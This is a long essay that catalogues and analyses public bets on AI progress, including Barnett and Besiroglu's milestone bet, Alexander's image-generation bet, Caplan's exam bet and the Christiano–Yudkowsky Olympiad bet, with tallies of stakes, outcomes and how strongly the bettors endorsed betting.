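In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They would win if AI reached no more than one of seven listed milestones by the deadline. Opponents could take even odds with a deadline of January 1, 2026, or give the pair 3:1 odds with a deadline of January 1, 2030.

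Barnett later went through the list and found fault with nearly all of it:

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Scores were heading for 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gets 25% |
| Use more than 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion of hardware, to train one model | Training runs were doubling in size every six months, which would be enough |
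| Score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Solve over 80% of the hardest coding problems in a set called APPS, with one try at each | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Win gold at the International Math Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| Load, unload and stack dishes at close to human speed, breaking almost none | He still thought they were right about this one |
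| Drive a Tesla with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

The pair took great care over how to measure each milestone, but much less over how hard the milestones were. They specified which cloud companies' prices would set the cost of a training run, and in a dispute over the dishwashing robot they would email the first author of the relevant paper. But Barnett downloaded the MATH problems only after Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on them in June 2022. He found that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, could solve some of them, and that the previous record of 6.9%, which had made the test look difficult, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model already three years old.

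Tomás B. took the even-odds bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. A third reader thought they had a bet, but Barnett told them they had only said they were open to one. The reader accepted this, so it doesn't count as an accepted bet.

Several commenters thought the odds on offer didn't match the claim the pair were attacking. Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance of winning to break even, but the alarmed post had claimed only a bit over 30%, so someone could agree with it and still turn down the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should consider the milestones far more likely. That is reasonable for exams and coding but less so for the rest of the list, since, as one commenter pointed out, an AI might take over every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

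Another commenter complained that a bettor would lock up money for eight years to earn 33%, less than the expected return on an index fund. That is about 3.8% a year. But the terms did not require Helm-Burger to hand over his $1,500 in advance, so he could have kept it in an index fund and collected the $500 as well.

Barnett had said from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. After Minerva, he put his chances at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, so he now expected only to break even on each. In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose, and on March 16, 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he conceded both bets.

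At that point it was still unclear whether AI had reached even one milestone. A commenter thought GPT-4 had probably passed the MMLU test. Barnett doubted it, because GPT-4 averaged 86.4% over 57 subjects and could easily have scored below 80% on a few. He conceded anyway, since he thought he could win only on a technicality and didn't find that interesting. He did not ask Besiroglu to do the same, and Besiroglu did not concede until December 23.

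Barnett asked both winners how to pay them. One replied that the money would go toward equipment for AI safety research, then edited the comment twice, first to add that Barnett had paid and then that Besiroglu had too. Barnett very likely paid the other winner as well, but no public confirmation has turned up, so only one of the two bets counts as honored.

The winner who confirmed payment had also asked for the right to reverse it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", presumably meaning that AI progress stalled. This was sensible because an early concession settles the bet on the loser's forecast rather than on the event. Another commenter noted that seven weak milestones did not make the loss certain, because most of them depended on the same general progress and a slowdown could have put several out of reach at once.

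Later events suggest the concession was right. AI won gold at the Olympiad in July 2025, and traders on Manifold at one stage gave the pair a 2% chance of winning the 2030 version. It is too early to tell whether Litt was right to concede, since his bet had more than three years left.

Barnett changed his views less than one might expect after losing. A reader argued that he should accept the three-to-seven-year estimate he had bet against. Barnett said that over two years his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI radically changing human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other delays to keep the two dates far apart. The bet tested the first forecast much more than the second, but the alarmed post was about the second.

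Barnett still thought the bet had been a serious mistake, "even on medium-to-long timeline views", and was surprised that more people hadn't taken it. One reader wondered whether people with short timelines didn't fully believe what they said. Barnett's explanation was that few of them had looked closely at the benchmarks either. If he is right, the lack of takers is weak evidence that anyone was insincere.

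### Alexander's early claim of victory

Alexander tried to claim an early win in his bet. In June 2022 DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. For example, it couldn't draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them. Alexander guessed that "a few months of future research" would fix this. Vitor replied that the failures came from DALL-E 2's lack of any internal model of the world, and that fixing them properly might require AI as capable as a person.

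Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms they agreed. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available, and they would give it five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven carrying a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a 3D image of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win $100 if at least one picture was right in every detail for three or more of the prompts. If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, would judge.

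The earliest pictures got none of the prompts right. In September 2022 Alexander tried Google's Imagen, decided that it had got three right, and announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his professional evaluators judge the pictures, and they accepted only one, a cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail. The robot standing in for a farmer didn't look like a farmer, and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander agreed to wait the full three years.

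Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, because a forecasting contest needed an answer, and accepted the results for two prompts. Traders on prediction markets had given Alexander a 62% chance of passing and were furious. In December 2024 Alexander looked at pictures from a newer version of Imagen and counted three successes. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm this, and this time he didn't claim to have won. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's image generator got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

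Alexander's mistake in 2022 is a common risk when one bettor grades the result. He counted three successes where Chen's evaluators counted one, and he stood to gain if doubtful details counted as correct. The terms made this worse because "every particular" sounds strict but doesn't specify how red a red basketball must be. The terms named a judge for disputes, but Chen's offer settled the argument in 2022.

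The test was also easier than it sounds, because the model had ten tries at each prompt and needed to pass only three prompts out of five. A model that got any one picture right only 7% of the time would have had a chance of 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, of passing each prompt, and so about a 53% chance of winning the bet for Alexander. This is partly why he came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he said got some pictures right by coincidence. ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first attempt, which is far better evidence of ability than the terms required.

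Alexander won the bet, but he had originally expected the problem to go away within months. It took about two and a half years by his own later grading, and three by the official test. Vitor's prediction did worse, unless one thinks that the image generators of mid-2025 were as capable as people. The argument about understanding continued, because ChatGPT still failed when Alexander asked for a fox wearing lipstick and holding a basketball and a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder carrying a key. Alexander suspected that the model was like a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

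The post ends with a request for Vitor to email about the $100. There is no record of a reply, or of Vitor accepting the ruling. Neither man had much reason to report a payment, since the stake was small and Vitor uses a pseudonym. The bet therefore counts as due and won, with payment unrecorded.

### Caplan's exam bet with Barnett

Barnett had lost one bet by underestimating AI, but in a bet with Bryan Caplan he backed its progress. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm and awarded it 31 out of 100, a D. He took this as a sign that the excitement was overdone, since by his estimate at least 95% of new technologies fall short of their promises. Barnett thought a D was astonishing progress for software that ten years earlier could hardly have produced a coherent answer, and challenged him to a bet.

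*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and mark its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A- on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 Barnett paid at the start. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, Caplan's heirs keep the money.

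It is unclear from the terms whether Caplan would return Barnett's $500 as well as paying $500 of his own, but Barnett could not profit otherwise. Assuming Caplan would, Barnett paid $500 in 2023 for a chance of receiving $1,000 in 2029. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if his chance of winning is 50%. If he could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, he needs a chance of about 67%, because his $500 would have grown to about $670. Caplan wrote that the terms already allow for expected inflation.

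GPT-4 came out less than two months later. Barnett gave it the same labor economics midterm and, trying to copy Caplan's strict marking, scored its answers at 66, where an A started at 60. Caplan then gave 73 to a separate set of GPT-4 answers that a reader had collected, enough for fourth place in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023), he admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me."

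Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers, although friends who knew the field told him it had no newer training data. To check, he gave it an exam for a course he had never taught before. Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class, and wrote, "This is the real deal."

When he announced the bet, one of his readers pointed out a weakness in his reliance on base rates. Someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right 95% of the time, but will miss every important technology until its importance is obvious.

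Caplan did not concede. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay. His estimate is consistent with the terms. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, it gets at least five As out of six about 89% of the time, which leaves Caplan an 11% chance of winning. Barnett wasn't sure that GPT-4 would win the bet for him. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he said the margin wasn't huge but AI had nearly six years left to improve. GPT-4's answers also varied a good deal between Caplan's set and Barnett's. On a question about credit markets and education, it answered "false" in Caplan's set and got 4 out of 10, but "true" in Barnett's and got full marks.

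In the same month, Barnett conceded his own bet with Helm-Burger, although he still had some chance of winning and almost seven years left. Caplan chose not to concede early, which preserves his small chance of winning and gives him several more years' use of the money. Both choices fit the agreed terms. The stake is fixed in dollars, so Caplan also gains a little from every year he waits.

As of December 6, 2026, there is no record that Caplan has conceded, paid, or given an AI all six exams. The bet isn't due for another two years. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was at one point January 2025. Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance of winning the exam bet.

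AI models are now probably capable enough for Caplan to lose his bet. Any remaining doubt is mostly about marking, because his exams test his own arguments as well as economics. On the new midterm, he took five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because it missed what he sees as the real purpose of basic income experiments, which is to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader complained that Caplan was penalizing GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics. An appeal to Tabarrok could exclude an unfair exam, but it probably wouldn't correct for Caplan's general preferences.

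### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Olympiad

The best-known result involved no money. Late in 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated how AI would develop, and chose the International Math Olympiad as something they could both make predictions about. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

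They had trouble finding anything else to bet on. Yudkowsky had named several outcomes he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could have won such a bet only when the end was already close. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

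The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit", a measure of how much more seriously people should take the winner. It comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies someone's odds between two competing views by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each view. If AI won gold, the ratio would be 16 / 8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, which is one bit because each doubling counts as one. If AI didn't win, the ratio would be 92 / 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

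For example, someone who thought in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Christiano were equally likely to have the better picture of AI should have moved to 2:1, or 67%, for Yudkowsky after a gold. Someone who started at 20% for Yudkowsky should have moved to 33%, and would still favor Christiano. If AI had failed to win gold, the first person would have moved to only about 52% for Christiano. Five independent results like the gold would bring that person to 32:1, or 97%, for Yudkowsky.

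Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight once may be too much. A commenter thought neither man had spent enough time on the question to justify it, and would have moved the odds by about 5%. Christiano broadly agreed and moved his suggestion about doubling to a footnote. The size of the update also depends on late changes of mind. Christiano first put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 below 4%, then raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. If he had stayed at 4%, a gold would have given Yudkowsky two bits. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could likewise state a higher figure in advance and gain more if he was right, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

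Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted rules on Manifold for when he would concede. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. Only complete solutions would count, but he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant the contest itself. If an AI had succeeded on the 2025 problems only that autumn, they would have been left arguing over which version of the bet counted.

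This never happened, because both OpenAI and Google announced gold-level scores in July. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers, and the contest's coordinators graded Google's. A commenter under Christiano's 2022 post later wrote that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Manifold dates the resolution to December 9, but I did not find Christiano's own statement or any reaction from Yudkowsky.

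Yudkowsky earned the one bit because he gave the gold a higher probability than Christiano did, but at 16% he too thought it would probably not happen. The models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule Christiano had set in 2022, so his low forecast of 4% was borne out. This earned him no credit against Yudkowsky, who had given no competing number.

Christiano had warned in 2022 that a gold might depend on an easy year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this is more or less what happened. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates how hard each problem is for people. By his ratings, five of the six 2025 problems were easy or medium, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was among the three hardest in that time. Epoch AI thought earlier models could already solve problems like those five, and that the new ones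 were mainly more reliable. Daniel Paleka, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had told Christiano in 2022 that a gold would be much easier for an AI than the hardest problem, because mechanical methods can solve many Olympiad problems. But Paleka was thinking of solvers specialized for particular kinds of problem, and OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose model.

The luck matters less than it seems in judging the two men, because both had estimated the probability of a gold in any of the years up to 2025, which included the chance of an easy year. It matters more in judging AI, since the same models might have missed gold on a harder set of problems.

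Christiano had also written that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second slightly more than doubles them, so he planned to treat the gold as about one bit of evidence on these questions too. In his comment before the 2025 contest, he added that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which suggests he had been changing his mind well before July.

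## Totals for each person and for the whole group

Eighteen AI bets agreed between 2008 and December 6, 2026, meet the strict rule. Four have come due, and only one of those has a public record of payment.

| Step | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 22 | |
| Offers that led to at least one bet | 16 | 73% of offers |
| Bets agreed | 18 | |
| Bets that have come due | 4 | 22% of bets agreed |
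| Due bets in which the loser admitted losing | 3 | 75% of due bets |
| Due bets with a confirmed payment | 1 | 25% of due bets |

There are more bets than successful offers because Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 challenge and the *AI 2027* invitation each led to two bets. The losers of the four bets that have come due owed a total of $1,850. Only one payment, of $500, is confirmed. There is no known default on the other three bets, and no record of a winner complaining.

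Three of the 18 bets meet the strict rule only if "prominent figure" is read generously. These are Ellen's bet with Abramovitch and Grilo's separate bets with Manheim and Colbourn. All five people are much better known among effective altruists than outside the movement. Without these three bets, the total is 15.

### How often offers were accepted

The 73% acceptance rate overstates how often offers were accepted, because many bets became public only once both sides had agreed, and a failed attempt would have left no trace. A fairer comparison uses only offers that were visible before anyone accepted them. At least seven of the 16 accepted offers meet that test: the *AI 2027* invitation, Barnett and Besiroglu's challenge, Moll's growth bet, Besiroglu's proposal to Litt, Grilo's to Manheim, the growth bet that Barnett and Sanders worked out on Twitter, and Ellen's bet on a crash. LessWrong's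 list of betting posts includes Ellen's April 2025 request for someone to bet on the AI market at 1:7 odds. Counting only these seven and the six offers that nobody took, the acceptance rate is 54%.

That figure still leaves out five offers made in comment threads. Thomas Kwa turned down two from Grilo. A reader commenting on Caplan's Bet On It post announcing the growth bet asked to join Barnett's side for another $500. Someone who had bet against Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a second bet after AI did unexpectedly well on the MATH problems, but Barnett declined, saying the mistake had been "being too careless in the first place". A stranger offered to copy Barnett and Besiroglu's bet at better odds and for almost any amount. There is no record that any of these offers led to a bet. Including them lowers the acceptance rate to 59% of all offers, or 39% of those that were visible in advance.

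A more thorough search would probably lower the share of offers accepted further, since failed offers are harder to find than agreed bets. The number of offers is therefore the least reliable figure in the table.

### The count for each person

The table below lists offers only if nobody accepted them, because it is often unclear who first proposed an accepted bet. The last column shows the most each person could lose, or could have lost, on agreed bets. For prepaid bets, it subtracts the money the pessimist has already received, so Yudkowsky's figure is $100 although the debt is $200.

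| Person | Offers without a taker | Bets agreed | Come due | Payment confirmed | Most they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan | 0 | 5 | 0 | | $7,850 |
| Matthew Barnett | 0 | 5 | 2 lost | 1 | $3,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | 0 | 3 | 2 lost, 1 won | 1 | $1,250 |
| Vasco Grilo | 2 | 2 | 0 | | €10,000 and $2,000 |
| Greg Colbourn | 0 | 2 | 0 | | €10,000 and $250 |
| *AI 2027* team | 0 | 2 | 0 | | $200 |
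| Gary Marcus | 2 | 1 | 0 | | $2,000 |
| Scott Alexander | 1 | 1 | 1 won | 0 | $100 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $100 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $100 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $1,000 |
| William MacAskill | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $10,000 |
| Benjamin Moll | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $40,000 |
| Miles Brundage | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $20,000 |
| Daniel Litt | 0 | 1 | 1 lost | 0 | $750 |
| Ted Sanders | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $4,000 |
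| David Manheim | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $1,000 |
| Remmelt Ellen | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $5,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 0 | 1 | 0 | | $25,000 |
| Freddie deBoer | 1 | 0 | | | |

Barnett and Besiroglu staked $1,000 jointly, so both rows include it. Alexander's figure assumes that he and Vitor staked equal amounts. The table omits six opponents with one bet each: Basch, Kulveit, Vitor, Tomás B., Helm-Burger and Self-Embedded Agent.

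Caplan or Barnett took part in eight of the 18 bets, and they bet against each other in two. Adding the bets made by Besiroglu, Grilo, and Kokotajlo with the *AI 2027* team brings the total to 14. The other four are Ellen's, Alexander's, Marcus's with Brundage, and MacAskill's with Moll.

One reason for the concentration is that a betting record attracts opponents. Caplan (2017) wrote that Yudkowsky was "genuinely impressed with my perfect public betting record". Caplan built that record on other subjects, including the survival of the euro, the repayment of the bank bailout, and US unemployment and inflation, for stakes of between $20 and $500 (Caplan 2016). None of Caplan's five AI bets has come due, and in all of them he bet against dramatic change.

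Another reason is that good terms take a lot of work, so people reuse them. Barnett wrote that finding good concrete bets on AI timelines is "really damn hard". Colbourn accepted Yudkowsky's terms with a larger stake, Grilo modeled a proposal to Colbourn on the same bet, and Barnett's growth bet with Caplan is based on the one with Sanders. As a result, the 18 bets cover fewer than 18 separate questions.

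Four of the bets have come due. Besiroglu was on one side of three of them, and two of those three depended on the same seven milestones. The four results therefore amount to three separate tests of forecasts, two of which involve Besiroglu.

### Stakes and dates

The two sides of the 18 bets have put up about $150,000 in total, counting a euro as $1.10. Five-sixths of that is in four bets: MacAskill–Moll, Ellen–Abramovitch, Grilo–Colbourn and Marcus–Brundage. In half of the bets, the two sides' stakes add up to $1,100 or less. The eight bets with Caplan or Barnett account for only about an eighth of the money.

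The four bets that have come due account for less than 3% of the money. No loser of a settled bet owed more than $750, so the record so far shows only how people behave when they lose a few hundred dollars. Moll's debt to MacAskill's chosen cause, if it ever falls due, would be more than 50 times $750.

Sixteen of the 18 bets are known to date from April 2022 or later. There is no record of a bet that meets the strict rule from 2008 through 2016, although the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate opened the period. Caplan and Yudkowsky made their bet in January 2017, and the date of Kokotajlo's bet with Self-Embedded Agent is unclear. Six of the 16 came in roughly the first five months of 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared. One of those six, between Grilo and Manheim, grew out of the comments on another, Ellen's.

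Few of the bets have come due, therefore, mostly because they are recent. If nobody makes or concedes another bet, eight of the 18 will have come due by the end of January 2028, 11 by the end of January 2029 and 14 by the end of 2030. The last four run to 2033 or later, and three of them will still be open in 2042 unless explosive economic growth or an economic collapse settles them first.

### Choices that change the totals

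The table shows how the totals change if one choice changes and everything else stays the same. Sums are rounded to the nearest $5,000.

| Choice | Bets agreed | Come due | Money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, as above | 18 | 4 | $150,000 |
| Leave out the three generous cases | 15 | 4 | $95,000 |
| Count the growth agreement as three bets | 20 | 4 | $400,000 |
| Add the two agreements with no money at stake | 20 | 5 | $150,000 |
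| Add Christiano's bets on self-driving cars | about 30 | about 16 | unknown |
| Loose rule, without market trades | about 36 | about 18 | over $400,000 |

Counting the growth agreement as three bets adds only two entries to the record but $250,000 to the money staked. Andrew Ho would then have put up half of the total.

The two agreements without money are Christiano's with Yudkowsky on the Olympiad and Kokotajlo's with Erdil on AI assistants. They barely affect the totals, although the Olympiad result is probably the most informative entry in the record.

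The acceptance rate depends on how the *AI 2027* invitation is counted, but the number of bets does not. The figures above count it as one successful offer. Many people sent the team proposals, and each proposal could count as a separate offer. If 20 of them came to nothing, for example, 17 of 43 offers would have succeeded, which is 40% instead of 73%. The team has not published how many came to nothing, so nobody can calculate this version of the rate.

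The largest change comes from a set of bets that Christiano made outside the usual argument about AGI. In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023, and then made similar bets about a dozen times because everyone disagreed. Christiano's own estimate in April 2016 was 60%. By July 2023 only Phoenix clearly qualified, and Christiano announced the losses. The bets fail the strict rule because there is no public record of the opponents' names. They pass the loose rule, since the terms are public and self-driving is an AI problem. (Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones included it too.)

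Under the strict rule, the side expecting faster progress won all four bets that have come due. Including Christiano's bets would reverse the pattern, with that side losing about 12 of 16. That count would also be misleading, because a dozen bets on the same cities and the same date test only one forecast. Counting them as one bet gives that side four wins and one loss.

The loss is also weaker evidence about Christiano's judgment than it appears from the number alone. Christiano later thought that 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate in 2016, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. About three years after the deadline, Waymo's website listed service in 11 US cities. Christiano concluded that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, though too slow to win the bets.

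The loose total also includes bruce's conditional gift to PauseAI US and the $1,000 side bet on Litt's opinion. It leaves out trades on play-money sites, which would number in the thousands and far outnumber everything else. There is no sensible loose total for offers either, because anyone who writes "I'd bet on that" with a date in a comment has arguably made one.

A few possible bets are in neither total because nobody has published enough about them. One is Besiroglu's bet with Mike Knoop. Manifold traders once gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning it. Counting it would raise the strict total to 19 and give Besiroglu four bets. The record also leaves out the small prepaid bets that Kokotajlo mentioned to Grilo and the commenter's 2008 bet with Yudkowsky, because the only evidence for each is one person's recollection.

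### Prominent people with no recorded bet

Many of the best-known people in the debate are missing from the table. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*; Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

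LessWrong's list of betting posts has more than 90 titles, and none announces an AI bet by any of them or by the head of a leading AI company. The same is true of the nine entries on the Effective Altruism Forum's list, four of which Grilo posted. This is weak evidence that these people have never offered a bet, because they mostly write and speak elsewhere. Confirming it for any of them would take a search of their X accounts, interviews and talks, which this count does not include.

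Two company heads have marginal roles in the record. Musk received both of Marcus's challenges, and Altman claimed to have won a private bet about one-person companies, but that bet meets neither rule. Hanson, who had argued for betting since before the 2008 debate, is not a party to any of the 18 bets.

If a fuller search found nothing, it would mean that the people who bet publicly on AI are mostly economists, bloggers and forecasters. Only a few of the bettors in the table, such as Besiroglu, Brundage and Kokotajlo, have worked at AI companies or on the technical study of AI progress.

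### Yudkowsky's bets on other subjects

Yudkowsky has a single entry, with $100 at risk, but a much larger wager on UFOs suggests that he does not dislike betting. In June 2023 a LessWrong user called RatsWrongAboutUAP offered immediate payment to anyone who would agree to owe a large sum if UFOs were found within five years to have an extraordinary cause, such as aliens or time travel. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's announcement of a bet of $150,000 against $1,000. He reasoned that aliens able to cross interstellar space could watch Earth with robots the size of bacteria, so they would not need to fly around in large visible craft.

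The terms cover only UFOs that people had seen before July 19, 2023. Yudkowsky added this limit partly in case a secret AI project produced strange flying objects later.

Yudkowsky's $150,000 stake is 1,500 times what they have at risk with Caplan, but the expected loss is small if an extraordinary cause is very unlikely. Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of such a cause is 1 in 151, or about 0.7%. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 gains $1,000 at the start and expects to lose $15 on average. The main drawback is the small risk of a ruinous loss, and Yudkowsky said $150,000 was the most they cared to stake at their current wealth.

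So a general reluctance to bet does not explain why Yudkowsky has so little money at stake on AI. On UFOs, Yudkowsky could be almost certain of winning and of being alive to enjoy the money. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't get those terms, except through a prepaid bet, which works much like an expensive loan. The UFO bet also shows that Yudkowsky will risk a large sum to make a public point when a stranger offers the right terms. Nobody is on record as offering Yudkowsky a prepaid bet on extinction for close to that amount.

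## How strongly the same people endorsed betting

Eighteen AI bets in almost 19 years is a small number if people in the debate believe they have a duty to bet, but unremarkable if they just like the idea. Some say that everyone who makes public claims should bet on them. Others apply that rule only to themselves, or praise betting without saying anyone has to do it.

### Caplan's rule and his record

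Caplan has endorsed betting most strongly. His 2012 oath bound only himself and anyone who chose to join him. He promised, among other things, to name a probability whenever someone asked for one, and he put a 3% chance on something in the oath being wrong. By January 2016 he was applying the rule to everyone, and on Econlib he called intellectuals who refuse to bet "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". In 2017 he told Econlib readers to stop following pundits who won't bet. His reason, given in *The Silence of the Bets* on Bet On It, is that frivolous thinkers vastly outnumber serious ones. He thinks that if people expected one another to bet, the frivolous would go quiet and the serious could hear each other.

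Caplan accepts that a single bet shows little, because anyone can win once by luck. He compares one bet to a tennis match and a long betting record to a tennis ranking. His own record was 14 wins out of 14 in June 2017 and 20 out of 20 by January 2020, when he put his inventory of bets in a public spreadsheet (Econlib (2020)). The latest total on record is 23 out of 23, which Gelman's blog discussed. Metaculus, which later opened a set of forecasting questions on his bets, described the streak as unbroken "for now".

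Caplan's count of his bets doesn't follow the strict rule. One of his readers noticed in 2020 that several entries covered bets with more than one person, so Caplan had won more than 20 bets. Another had asked in 2016 whether anyone ever accepted his 2008 offer of up to five $100 bets on the bank bailout, which he had listed as a win. If nobody did, it was only an offer.

A perfect record is also an odd goal. Someone who takes ten bets at 4:1 odds, each with a 30% chance of success, will on average win three and lose seven. They gain 12 times their stake on the wins and lose seven times their stake on the others, so they finish five stakes ahead despite losing most of their bets. Some of Caplan's readers would rather judge bettors by the money they make. Others point out that his wins span many subjects and often come from betting that things will stay roughly as they are. None of the 23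 settles anything about AI, and betting on little change has already served him badly there, on the exam bet.

Caplan has followed his own betting advice on AI, although his promise to pay promptly remains untested there. He has come closest to breaking the oath over a bet on global temperatures. A reader on Bet On It wrote that Caplan was certain to lose the bet and should concede, and was disappointed that he had claimed to be "right in spirit", which the oath bars a loser from saying. Caplan hasn't formally lost yet, because the bet runs until the late 2020s, but if the reader reports him accurately, he has already made that excuse.

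### Hanson and Tabarrok

Hanson argued for bets long before Caplan. *Could gambling save science?* (Hanson, 1995) proposed a market in which scientists could stake their reputations on disputed questions, because universities tend to reward being popular over being right. Later, in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on Overcoming Bias, he regretted that so few groups give extra respect to claims that the speaker offers to bet on. This rule applies to everyone, but it is mainly about how listeners should respond. A person who never bets doesn't break it and only loses the extra respect.

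Tabarrok directs his argument at professional forecasters. In 2012 the public editor of the New York Times criticized Nate Silver, whose election model the paper then published, for offering a critic a bet. One worry was that a bettor has a stake in the result. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that Silver could choose his side by coin flip. If his model gave Barack Obama a 75% chance, 3:1 odds would be fair to both sides, and Silver should be equally happy to back Obama or Mitt Romney. Tabarrok wanted the Times to bet part of Silver's salary this way and tell him which side he was on only after the election.

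Choosing the side at random removes the conflict of interest, but it also removes the penalty for a bad forecast. If Obama's true chance was only 50%, risking $300 to win $100 on Obama would lose $100 on average, and risking $100 to win $300 on Romney would gain $100. A coin toss between the two bets would average zero, whatever Obama's true chance was. To penalize a forecaster for being wrong, Tabarrok would have to let the critic pick the side.

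Neither Hanson nor Tabarrok has an AI bet on record. Tabarrok once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, but on AI he has only agreed to help referee two of Caplan's bets.

### Yudkowsky, Alexander and LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, where many of the AI bets began, come close to saying that everyone should bet. On the site's page about betting, they call it "rationally virtuous" but allow exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. A member of Chicago's rationality group went further in *Wanna bet?*, calling betting "in many cases a moral imperative". The group had told its members, as homework, to make at least one bet before their next meeting. This member had challenged a handful of people online, but none accepted.

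The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, describes betting more mildly, as something some people there do to show how strongly they hold a view, to find the point a debate depends on, or to challenge a critic who seems insincere.

Yudkowsky has praised betting but has not called it a duty. When readers questioned Caplan's record in 2017, Yudkowsky replied that Caplan wins a lot of bets and "It means something important". In 2016 Yudkowsky lost two large bets, one of them against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky had taken the same side as a group of highly rated forecasters. The AlphaGo bet is not among the 18 because he published neither the terms nor his opponent's name.

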